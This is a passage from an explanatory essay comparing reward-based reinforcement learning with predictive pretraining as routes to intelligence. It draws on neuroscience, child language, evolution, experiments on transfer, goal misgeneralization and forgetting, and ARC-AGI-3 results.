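In a research note of December 5, 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well their base model predicts and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indexes let models use as many tokens as are useful, so a model that gains more from extra tokens can score higher without a lower loss. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and then more from better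 base models, the total could have kept rising at a steady rate. This is only a hypothesis, but it agrees with the comparison of GPT-4o and o3.

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a reply to Pachocki, who wants AI companies to use loss in setting common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all.

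Among Anthropic's models, for example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Gains in score are also not proportional to falls in loss. The loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the score rose by nearly the same amount each time, 4.7 points and then 4.8.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. To show that a high loss needn't mean low ability, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could still be brilliant at everything else. According to Kaplan, more ordinary changes can also raise the loss without making the finished model worse, such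 as altering the learning rate at the end of pretraining or training on an objective other than next-token prediction.

### Why the credit doesn't add up

These figures don't give a consistent estimate of how much of a model's ability came from each kind of training. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o and had a log-perplexity 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra should correspond to a gain of 51 points. The actual gain was 49, which seems to leave nothing for reward. But o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and OpenAI continued to use reinforcement learning after that. The two estimates add up to 73 points, 24 more than the actual gain.

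One reason is that a point on the index may not mean the same thing at different levels. Another is that the effect of each kind of training depends on the other. If a model's ability is its knowledge multiplied by its skill in using that knowledge, and each doubles from 1 to 2, ability rises from 1 to 4. Whichever doubles first adds 1, and the other adds 2. The experiments on base models suggest that real training works a bit like this, since the same reinforcement learning improves a good base model much more than a poor one.

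So there may be no single answer to what share of recent progress came from reward, but we can estimate roughly what a model would lose without each kind of training. Without the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason, o3 would probably be something like GPT-4o, a useful chatbot that is much worse at hard problems. If it had skipped pretraining instead, it would be guessing ten-token answers with a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of being right.

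## What brains, children and evolution suggest

Animals learn without reading trillions of words or practising for hundreds of years. Supporters of both reward and prediction cite animal learning as evidence that their own method works. Experiments on brains and behaviour cover one lifetime at most, so they are relevant to the sole-signal claim. Evolution took far longer and is relevant mainly to the explanatory claim.

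### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, a second group never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats fed from the start. The third group had evidently learned the layout during the ten days without food but had no reason to use it until food appeared, a pattern psychologists call latent learning.

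A learner that changes only in response to reward would have learned nothing in those ten days and would have caught up slowly afterwards. Suppose the maze has ten junctions, and after each choice the rat shifts its estimate of future reward at the junction it just left towards its estimate for the next one. The first meal then changes only the estimate for the final junction, and the second also changes the one before it. At one meal a day, the effect takes ten days to reach the entrance. Some algorithms are faster because they credit every choice on the way to the food, but they credit the wrong turns too.

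Even without food, the rats may have found it rewarding to leave the maze or to satisfy their curiosity by exploring it. That could explain why they kept moving, but they must also have stored the layout in a form they could use as soon as food appeared. Agents with a world model or forward–backward representations can do this. The experiment therefore counts against the sole-signal claim as an account of how rats learn, but it fits the looser conjecture of Silver and colleagues.

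### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

The best evidence that brains use a form of reinforcement learning comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons with the reward prediction error, the measure of surprise in Gershman's proposal, which reinforcement learning algorithms also use to update a value function. It is positive when things turn out better than the estimate and negative when they turn out worse. Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time, shortly before a monkey gets juice worth 1. Ignoring discounting, the errors are:

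| | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, with juice | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, with juice | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, without juice | +1 | −1 |

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments behaved much like this, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026). They fired more for unexpected juice or for a cue that predicted juice, didn't react to juice the monkey fully expected, and fired less when expected juice didn't arrive.

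This match is only a correlation, but a later experiment shows that dopamine causes learning. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and a lamp then starts coming on with the tone, the rat learns little about the lamp because it already expects the food. This effect is called blocking. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during this kind of training, and the rats did learn about the second cue. This is what should happen if a burst of dopamine acts as the prediction error that expected food doesn't produce.

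Reward is very probably one of the brain's training signals. The experiments don't show that it is the only one, and some recent results suggest that even dopamine has roles besides signalling reward.

### Dopamine without reward

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine while rats experienced pairs of cues unrelated to food. Cue A always came before B, and C before D. At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine. The bursts shrank with repetition, but more for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C. When the researchers reversed the order for a second group of rats, the bursts for B and D returned immediately. Novelty can't explain their return, since the rats already knew the cues well.

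The rats in the main experiment then learned that B meant food. In a final test, those with normally working brains also looked for food more often after A than after C, although food had never followed A. They had combined what they learned without reward with what they learned from it, much as Tolman's rats had.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of error in mice. The mice had to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly low or mostly high. In a part of the brain called the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved, but less so as each movement became a predictable response to its sound. An unfamiliar sound made the dopamine increase larger again, while an unexpectedly large or small reward had no significant effect. When the researchers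 stimulated dopamine release there as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice again.

Action prediction errors strengthen whatever an animal already does often, so the animal can't learn from them which choice earns a reward. In the researchers' model, the animal learns the right choice from reward prediction errors, and action prediction errors help turn that choice into a stable habit.

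Other critics accept that dopamine helps animals learn about reward, but think the standard formula is wrong. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained mice to associate a tone with sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds after each reward for the next tone, and the other waited 600 seconds.

| | 60-second wait | 600-second wait |
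|---|---|---|
| Pairings before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Pairings before the mice licked at the tone | 94 | 8.8 |
| Pairings per day | 50 | 6 |

Both groups began licking at the tone after one and a half to two hours of training, so removing about nine in ten rewards barely affected how long learning took. In the usual models, an animal learns a fixed fraction of what remains to be learned from each pairing of tone and reward, so the mice with more pairings should have learned much sooner. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each reward makes the animal look back at what came before it, and the animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rare. If that is right, animals may learn more from sparse rewards than standard algorithms do.

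The dispute isn't settled. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends this kind of backward-looking model against an experiment in which Qian and colleagues found evidence for the older, forward-looking view. Dudhabhate and Costa note that dopamine mostly fits the standard formula in tasks that a simple reinforcement learning algorithm can solve, but departs from it in more complex ones. They expect researchers to either improve the theory significantly or abandon it.

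If Burke and colleagues are right, animals still learn from reward, but by a different rule. The sole-signal claim faces a bigger problem if Costa and colleagues are right that the brain's best-known reward signal also helps animals learn to predict events that have no reward attached.

### Different kinds of learning in one brain

In *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999), the neuroscientist Kenji Doya suggested a way for several kinds of learning to work together. He proposed distinguishing these three brain regions by how they learn rather than by whether they deal with movement or the senses.

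| Region | Kind of learning | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | Unsupervised | Patterns in its inputs |
| Basal ganglia (which include the striatum) | Reinforcement | Reward, through dopamine |
| Cerebellum | Supervised | Errors, such as missing a target |

*Neural mechanisms of learning and control*, a 2001 paper by Doya and his co-authors, describes the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum as having evolved for different kinds of learning. In someone washing dishes, for example, the cortex would learn what plates look like, the basal ganglia would learn whether to wash a plate now or leave it to soak, and the cerebellum would learn to reach for it accurately.

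The division now looks too neat. The cerebellum is connected to the basal ganglia and helps process reward, and the dopamine experiments suggest that the striatum learns from more than reward. But the proposal about the cortex has recently received strong support.

In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025), Zhong, Baptista and colleagues trained mice to run through virtual corridors with pictures on the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. Thirsty mice could get water in only one corridor, and after about two weeks they licked in anticipation there. Another group of mice, which weren't thirsty, ran through the same corridors for a similar time without getting water. The researchers recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex, before and after training.

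In both groups, many more neurons in the medial (inner) visual areas came to respond differently to the two corridors. This didn't happen in mice that had seen only striped walls, so running in virtual reality wasn't enough to cause it. The researchers then added a corridor with a different section of the same leaf picture, and gave no water there. The rewarded mice learned to tell it from the original. In the unrewarded mice, the cortex also came to respond differently to the two leaf corridors.

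One change occurred only with reward. In the anterior (front) visual areas of the thirsty mice, a group of neurons became active in the rewarded corridor and fell silent when the water arrived. These neurons seemed to be predicting reward.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether experience without reward helps later learning. Eleven mice spent ten days running through the picture corridors without water, seven did the same with striped corridors, and five had no such practice. All the mice then trained with water for five days. On the first day that they had to lick to get the water, only the mice that had already seen the pictures learned to tell the corridors apart. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the early experience had sped up learning but had not obviously improved the final result.

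This closely resembles pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Reward still had a role, since the mice could not learn where the water was just by looking at leaves. But earlier researchers had usually attributed changes like those in the medial areas to training on a task, and here they happened without such training.

The experiment doesn't show what rule the cortex follows. It could be predicting what comes next, or strengthening connections by something like Hebbian learning. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) provides indirect evidence by comparing artificial networks with recordings from mice. The best match came from a form of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to tell different images apart while treating altered versions of the same image as alike. Networks trained on labelled pictures matched less well, although earlier work in primates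 had found the two kinds of network about equally good.

### Why perception may need protection from reward

Steven Byrnes (2021), in an essay with the same title as Glukhov's "Reward is not enough", argues that some parts of a brain must not learn from its main reward signal. He imagines Ned, whose whole brain changes after a bad experience to make that experience less likely. On a camping trip, Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he could become less keen on camping, which is useful. But he could also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or his visual system could become worse at recognising spiders.

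Byrnes calls this wishful thinking. He says brains avoid it because low-level perception learns by prediction, and the regions that calculate reward either learn from other signals or don't learn at all. The results from mouse cortex fit this view well.

The argument doesn't apply equally to every agent, because reward can train perception when the reward comes from outside the agent. Ned's punishment is the fright, which depends on his seeing the spider. If only the bite punished him, failing to recognise spiders would lead to more bites, and he would learn to see them. Similarly, AlphaZero can't win more games by misreading the board, because the rules determine who has won. An animal has no such external source of reward. Its brain has to work out from its senses whether things are going well, so it has to keep those senses accurate.

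Byrnes also thinks that a young songbird needs more than one reward signal. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides how the bird spends its day should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because that is when the bird most needs practice. He cites neuroscientists who think songbirds' brains use separate signals for the two. A designer might be able to derive both signals from a single long-term goal, but the bird would still be learning from two rewards.

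### How children learn to talk

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain language by its consequences. A child who says "milk" and gets some will say it again, and listeners' reactions gradually shape the rest of the child's speech. In a famous 1959 review, Noam Chomsky argued that "reinforcement" has a clear meaning when a rat presses a lever for food, but that Skinner stretched the term until it meant almost nothing, for example by suggesting that writers are rewarded by the thought of readers centuries later. Chomsky also pointed out that children pick up a great deal of language just by listening, and can understand and produce sentences they have never heard before.

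In a 1970 study, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined what parents reward, using recordings of three young children talking with their parents at home. Parents' approval depended on whether a remark was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. One mother approved of "Her curl my hair" because she was curling the child's hair. Another child said, in good English, that a television programme was on a Tuesday, and was told that this was wrong because it was on a different day. Brown and Hanlon also considered whether being understood might be a subtler reward for good grammar, but parents gave relevant answers to badly formed questions about as often as to well-formed ones.

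Later researchers found that parents are somewhat more likely to repeat or rephrase a young child's sentence if it contains a mistake, but this signal is very noisy. In 1993 the psychologist Gary Marcus calculated that a child would have to say the same wrong sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from such reactions that it was wrong. Rephrasing may also help by giving the child an example to learn from, rather than a reward. If a child says "he goed" and the father answers "yes, he went", the child hears the right word when it is most useful.

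Silver and colleagues have a better theory of language than Skinner's, since theirs doesn't require anyone to reward correct grammar. In their view, language is rewarding because of what it achieves. Someone who understands a warning avoids harm, and someone who can negotiate gets more food. This is a good explanation of why people have language and why a child would want to talk, but it doesn't explain as well why a child who can already get juice by saying "want juice" goes on to master the past tense. Perhaps sounding like other people is rewarding in itself, but the child must still find out how they sound, and the obvious way is to listen.

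Prediction doesn't have this difficulty. A child who expects "goed" and hears "went" has made an error and can learn from it, even if nobody is paying attention. Language models show that this kind of learning can produce nearly perfect grammar without reward, but they usually need far more words than a child hears. A child may hear about 100 million words by the early teens, while DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on over 100,000 times as many tokens. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM competition have trained models on 100 million words or fewer, and the best have learned much of English grammar. So the difference in quantity may matter less for grammar than for knowledge.

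Chomsky argued that children are born with much of the structure of grammar. If he is right, neither reward nor prediction during childhood fully explains how they learn grammar, and we also have to ask what evolution supplied.

### Is evolution a reward maximiser?

Silver and colleagues write that reproductive success can be seen as one possible reward that led to natural intelligence. In their view, evolution may explain the brain a baby starts with, and trial-and-error learning may explain how that brain develops into an adult's. Rewards the brain computes for itself would drive this learning.

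Byrnes complains that "Reward is enough" doesn't clearly separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. He says that if evolution counts as reinforcement learning, it is trivially true that reward was enough to produce perception and language, because evolution did produce them. If the claim is about learning within a lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false, because brains also use prediction, other training signals and circuits fixed from birth.

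Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, including copies passed on by an animal's relatives. Suppose a squirrel's alarm call loses it one offspring on average but saves three of its sister's. The sister has a one in two chance of sharing the gene for calling, so on average the gene gains 1.5 copies for every one it loses. It can therefore spread even though the squirrel that calls has fewer young.

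Selection for reproduction has led to intelligence in some species, but most leave descendants without it. Bacteria live in the same complex environment as people and reproduce extremely well without a brain. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to find a good rock, then settles there for life and absorbs most of that brain. These examples are a problem for the argument that almost any reward will require intelligence if the environment is complex enough.

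As Vamplew and colleagues pointed out, evolution produced animals that pursue many goals besides reproduction, and many people even use contraception. If people's abilities serve reproduction, that explains why those abilities spread, but it doesn't describe what people learn from.

There is also a limit to how much evolution can pass on. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador described this "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 100 billion, so a full list of the connections would need

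$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take about 63,000 bits, so its genome could easily specify every one.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, ways of learning and some built-in rewards, rather than anything like a finished set of weights. Zador thinks compact rules can still produce a lot of ready-made behaviour. He thinks animals depend on it heavily, since many can walk or hunt soon after birth, and a newborn gazelle can run from a lion. On his view, much of what looks like very efficient learning is possible only because evolution prepared the brain for it.

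Evolution's success is poor evidence that an agent starting from random weights could become generally intelligent through reward in one lifetime. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years after the first nervous systems appeared, and it acted on enormous numbers of animals at once. A 20-year-old person has been alive for about 630 million seconds.

Evolution may even be evidence against the claim that reward is the only learning signal needed. If selection is a kind of reward maximisation, it has produced animals that can learn without reward during their lifetimes. Rats learn mazes before there is any food in them, and the visual cortex of mice learns to tell pictures apart whether or not the mice get water.

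## Which training gives more flexible behaviour

Tolman's rats changed how they ran a maze within a day or so of finding food there. General intelligence requires this kind of flexibility because it includes achieving goals in new situations. But flexibility consists of several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. A kitchen robot might wash up well in a neighbour's kitchen but be unable to lay a table when asked. Or it might learn to lay tables and lose its skill at washing up.

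Researchers can measure three of these abilities fairly directly. Transfer is how well a system performs, without more training, when details of a familiar task change. Adopting a new goal means pursuing a goal that the system is given only after training. Researchers measure continued learning by how fast a system learns its hundredth skill compared with its first, and by how much it retains of the earlier ones.

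### Transfer to changed tasks

The best-known comparison of reward and imitation is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training a model to imitate examples. The researchers used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that accepts both text and pictures. Its two tasks were playing a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, and following directions through city streets. They trained one copy of the model to imitate correct solutions and another with reward, then compared the two at similar amounts of computing.

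The researchers then tested the models under changed rules. Jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 in training, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave these new values. With a king, a jack and two 2s, adding the four cards makes 24 under the old rule but 28 under the new one, so a correct answer becomes 13 + 11 + 2 − 2 = 24. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to switch to left and right. The researchers also changed the pictures, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

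| What changed in the test | Before | After more imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards described in text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (cards shown in pictures) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions (streets described in text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions (streets shown in pictures) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
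| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In every row, imitation made the model worse and reward made it better. When the rules changed, reward added only 3 to 11 points, so most of the gap came from the harm done by imitation. When the pictures changed, reward produced much larger gains. Chu and colleagues found that it had improved how well the model recognised what was in the picture, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

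The "before" column shows results for a model that had already been trained to imitate some solutions. When the researchers skipped that stage, the model produced rambling text instead of answers in the required format, and reinforcement learning failed. When they continued the imitation stage for too long, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's ability to handle new rules. R1-Zero succeeded without an imitation stage, but it started from a far larger base model.

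The two copies differed in more than their training signal. During reinforcement learning, a checker flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. The copy trained this way therefore had examples of its own mistakes and the checker's comments on them, which the other copy's training examples didn't contain. Allowing ten checks instead of one raised the gain on problems with changed card values from about half a point to six points.

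The variety of prompts may matter even more. Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues returned to the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), and pointed out that if every training prompt gives the same card values, a model trained by imitation can ignore those values. When they varied the instructions during training and used examples with written-out reasoning, imitation transferred as well as reinforcement learning or better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the explanation in the data, and proposes closing the gap by filtering the examples that a model imitates. Reinforcement learning often does some filtering automatically, since GRPO makes no use of questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

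The experiment by Chu and colleagues is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning transfers better than ordinary imitation, but much weaker evidence that reward itself is the cause. It also compares reward with imitation of a narrow set of solutions, not with the broad prediction that had earlier given the model its knowledge of cards and streets.

Agents that learn a single video game from reward cope very badly with changes to it. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues trained an agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When they moved the paddle up slightly, the agent's score fell sharply. Later agents have the same weakness, and *HackAtari* (2024) provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games to test for it. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. That should make the game easier, but agents trained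 on normal Pong do worse, apparently because they learned to watch the opponent's paddle, which usually moves in line with the ball.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with several algorithms and network designs on simplified versions of the games the agents had trained on. The agents' performance dropped sharply, while people's did not. The agents had found shortcuts that worked in the original games and had never failed during training.

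More varied training makes behaviour much more flexible. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically, and found that agents sometimes had to train on 10,000 different levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. XLand's agents, whose training was far more varied, could cope with some new kinds of game. The Llama model was pretrained on a huge range of text and pictures, while an Atari agent has seen only one game. This difference in variety probably explains more of the contrast between them than the use of reward does.

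### Adopting a new goal

An agent can keep its skills in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and tries to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

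Getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so reward couldn't have taught the agent to prefer one. The agent learned whichever was easier for its network to pick up. The number of levels made no difference by itself. An agent in a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels and still didn't reliably go for the coin, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

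Varying the coin's position during training solves the problem surprisingly easily. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins in the rest of it. In the 2023 experiment, one agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels, without receiving any information about reward there. Even without that information, the new levels show that the coin and the wall are separate things, so a learner can consider which of them the earlier reward depended on.

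An imitator that learned from recordings of people playing the original levels would face the same ambiguity, and pure prediction doesn't avoid it either. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test of Gopher, a language model trained only to predict text. The researchers gave it a prompt with examples in which a computer asks for the value of each unknown letter in a sum and then works out the total. When they next gave it a sum with no unknown letters, the model still asked a question, such as what the number 6 was. It had learned from the examples to always ask something before answering.

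A language model has the advantage that a user can correct this by changing the prompt. The CoinRun agent had no input for instructions, so changing its goal meant changing its weights. This difference comes from the design of the two systems, and we shouldn't credit it to prediction without checking at which stage of training a language model learns to use a prompt.

Pretraining supplies much of this ability. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a base model, could do tasks such as translation or simple arithmetic from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. But base models don't reliably follow plain requests, since they may continue a question with more questions. OpenAI made InstructGPT in 2022 by training GPT-3 further, first to imitate good responses and then by reinforcement learning from people's preferences. People preferred its answers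 to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

Reward isn't essential for this step. In a 2023 experiment called LIMA, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses, with no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the world, so during pretraining it must have learned most of what it needed to carry out the requests.

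Flexible behaviour doesn't require prediction either, at least for simple goals. XLand's agents learned from reward to read a formula that specified their goal, and Meta Motivo can act on a new reward without further training. In both cases the designers varied the goal during training and gave the agent an input that depended on it. An agent trained on one goal doesn't need such an input and will probably learn to ignore it, as the imitators in the card game ignored the card values. Text has the advantage of already describing an enormous variety of goals, so nobody has to write a reward for each one.

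### Learning more without losing old skills

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn something new, because the same weights serve both. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than imitation, even when both reach the same performance on the new task. They compared the methods on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and on a task for a simulated robot.

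Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works with the model's own attempts. Suppose the kitchen robot puts a clean plate on the left shelf 40% of the time, on the right shelf 10% of the time, and on the floor 50% of the time. Either shelf is fine. If training on reward removes the failures and keeps the successes in proportion, the robot will use the left shelf 80% of the time and the right shelf 20%. The KL divergence of its new behaviour from its old is then

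$$0.8 \log \frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \log \frac{0.2}{0.1} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

Suppose the robot instead imitates a person who always uses the right shelf. It succeeds just as often, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Imitation has changed a harmless habit as well as a bad one, and the extra changes to the robot's weights may interfere with other skills.

Pari and colleagues checked this in a small network that had to answer "even or odd" by naming any digit of the right kind, so many answers were correct. The further the network's answers moved from its original ones, the more it forgot, whichever training method they used. This shift accounted for about 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and about 71% in the language model. They also designed a set of examples that moved the small network's answers as little as possible, and training it to imitate them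 caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The benefit therefore comes from learning answers close to those the model already gives, and doesn't depend on reward, though reinforcement learning tends to find such answers without anyone having to design them.

If reinforcement learning changes a model only as much as necessary, the model will keep its old skills but is unlikely to find solutions far from its usual ones. This may limit what reward can add, and it fits the small gains in pass@k after many reinforcement learning experiments. Imitation can change a model more, for better or worse.

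Besides forgetting what they have learned, networks can lose the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then two others, and so on for 2,000 pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower its score. Its accuracy still fell from as high as 89% on early pairs to 77% on the last, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Over time, some weights grew very large, many units (artificial neurons) stopped responding to anything, and others came to duplicate one another.

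The photographs came with labels rather than rewards, so the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning may be especially prone to it, because an agent's experience changes as its behaviour improves. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the researchers changed how slippery the floor was every two million simulation steps. The robot adapted less and less well. With PPO's usual settings, its performance eventually fell even when the floor stayed the same.

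Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, replaces a few little-used units at a time. It scores each unit by a running average of

$$|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's activity and the $w_{ik}$ are the strengths of its connections to the next layer. A unit with an activity of 0.5 and outgoing connections of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.3. One with an activity of 2 but connections that add up to only 0.01 scores 0.02, so the algorithm would replace it first. The new unit gets random incoming connections, and its outgoing connections start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network. It's also safe from replacement for a while, which gives it time to become useful. In a layer of 500 units, with a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, the algorithm replaces a unit about every 200 steps.

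With this method, the image network didn't lose accuracy over the long sequence of pairs. The walking robot also kept adapting when the researchers combined the method with a mild penalty on large weights. These are strong results for small networks, but they don't show that the method will work for a large language model. They also don't address forgetting. If the kitchen robot goes a year without baking, the units it uses for baking may score low enough for the algorithm to replace them. Sutton hopes related ideas will protect old skills, but that needs separate evidence.

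A system can also keep learning by storing new knowledge in a memory or notes while its weights stay fixed, as AdA and many language model agents do. This avoids both kinds of damage, but the system can use only what it can find and fit into its working memory.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests transfer, goal-finding and short-term learning together. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of actions, and must work out the rules and the aim without instructions. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

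Scores depend on how few actions a player needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the score for each completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the number taken by a fairly good human player on a first try. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, people need 20 actions for each, and a model completes the first three in 20, 40 and 80 actions. Its scores for those levels are 1, 0.25 and 0.06, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 out of 15. Its score for the game is therefore only about 11%. The foundation says people can solve all the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

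When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model scored far higher by December. The table combines Faisal's figures with the launch scores and with the GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets a model carry its notes from one move to the next. The adapter, which differs between companies, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

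| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it described each game to itself as a set of logical rules and developed a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning. In effect, it built a world model of each game while playing, without any change to its weights.

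All these models first learned to predict text and then had a lot of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their scores which kind of training mattered more. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 base models still did poorly on the first and easiest set of ARC puzzles, while reasoning models did well. This gives some support to the added-signal claim, but as usual the comparison is confounded because reasoning models also use far more computing on each answer.

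The same paper argued that reasoning models work well only where their base model has enough knowledge and their training included an exact check of correctness. The later scores make that look too pessimistic, unless the developers trained their models on many similar games. Models may have been trained on similar data for the earlier puzzles too. Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation tried to prevent this with the games by making the private ones differ from the public ones.

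Reinforcement learning without pretraining has done much worse. StochasticGoose, a small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen, won a preview contest in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that it scored 12.58%, ahead of every entry that used a language model. But it took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, or about 14,000 per level. The official leaderboard allows five times as many actions as a person typically takes, so StochasticGoose would have run out very early. Its developers call their method reinforcement learning, but the network learned from whether the screen changed, which resembles curiosity more than a reward for winning.

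By mid-2026, the same team led the main contest with an entry built on a pretrained open language model, Qwen 3.6, which wrote and ran small programs to study each game. ARC Prize reports that the second and third places also went to pretrained models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files, and did not update their weights in response to the test games. After six hours of play, one of the submissions switched to weights trained with extra reinforcement learning, but Frieder credits the result to a combination of many choices.

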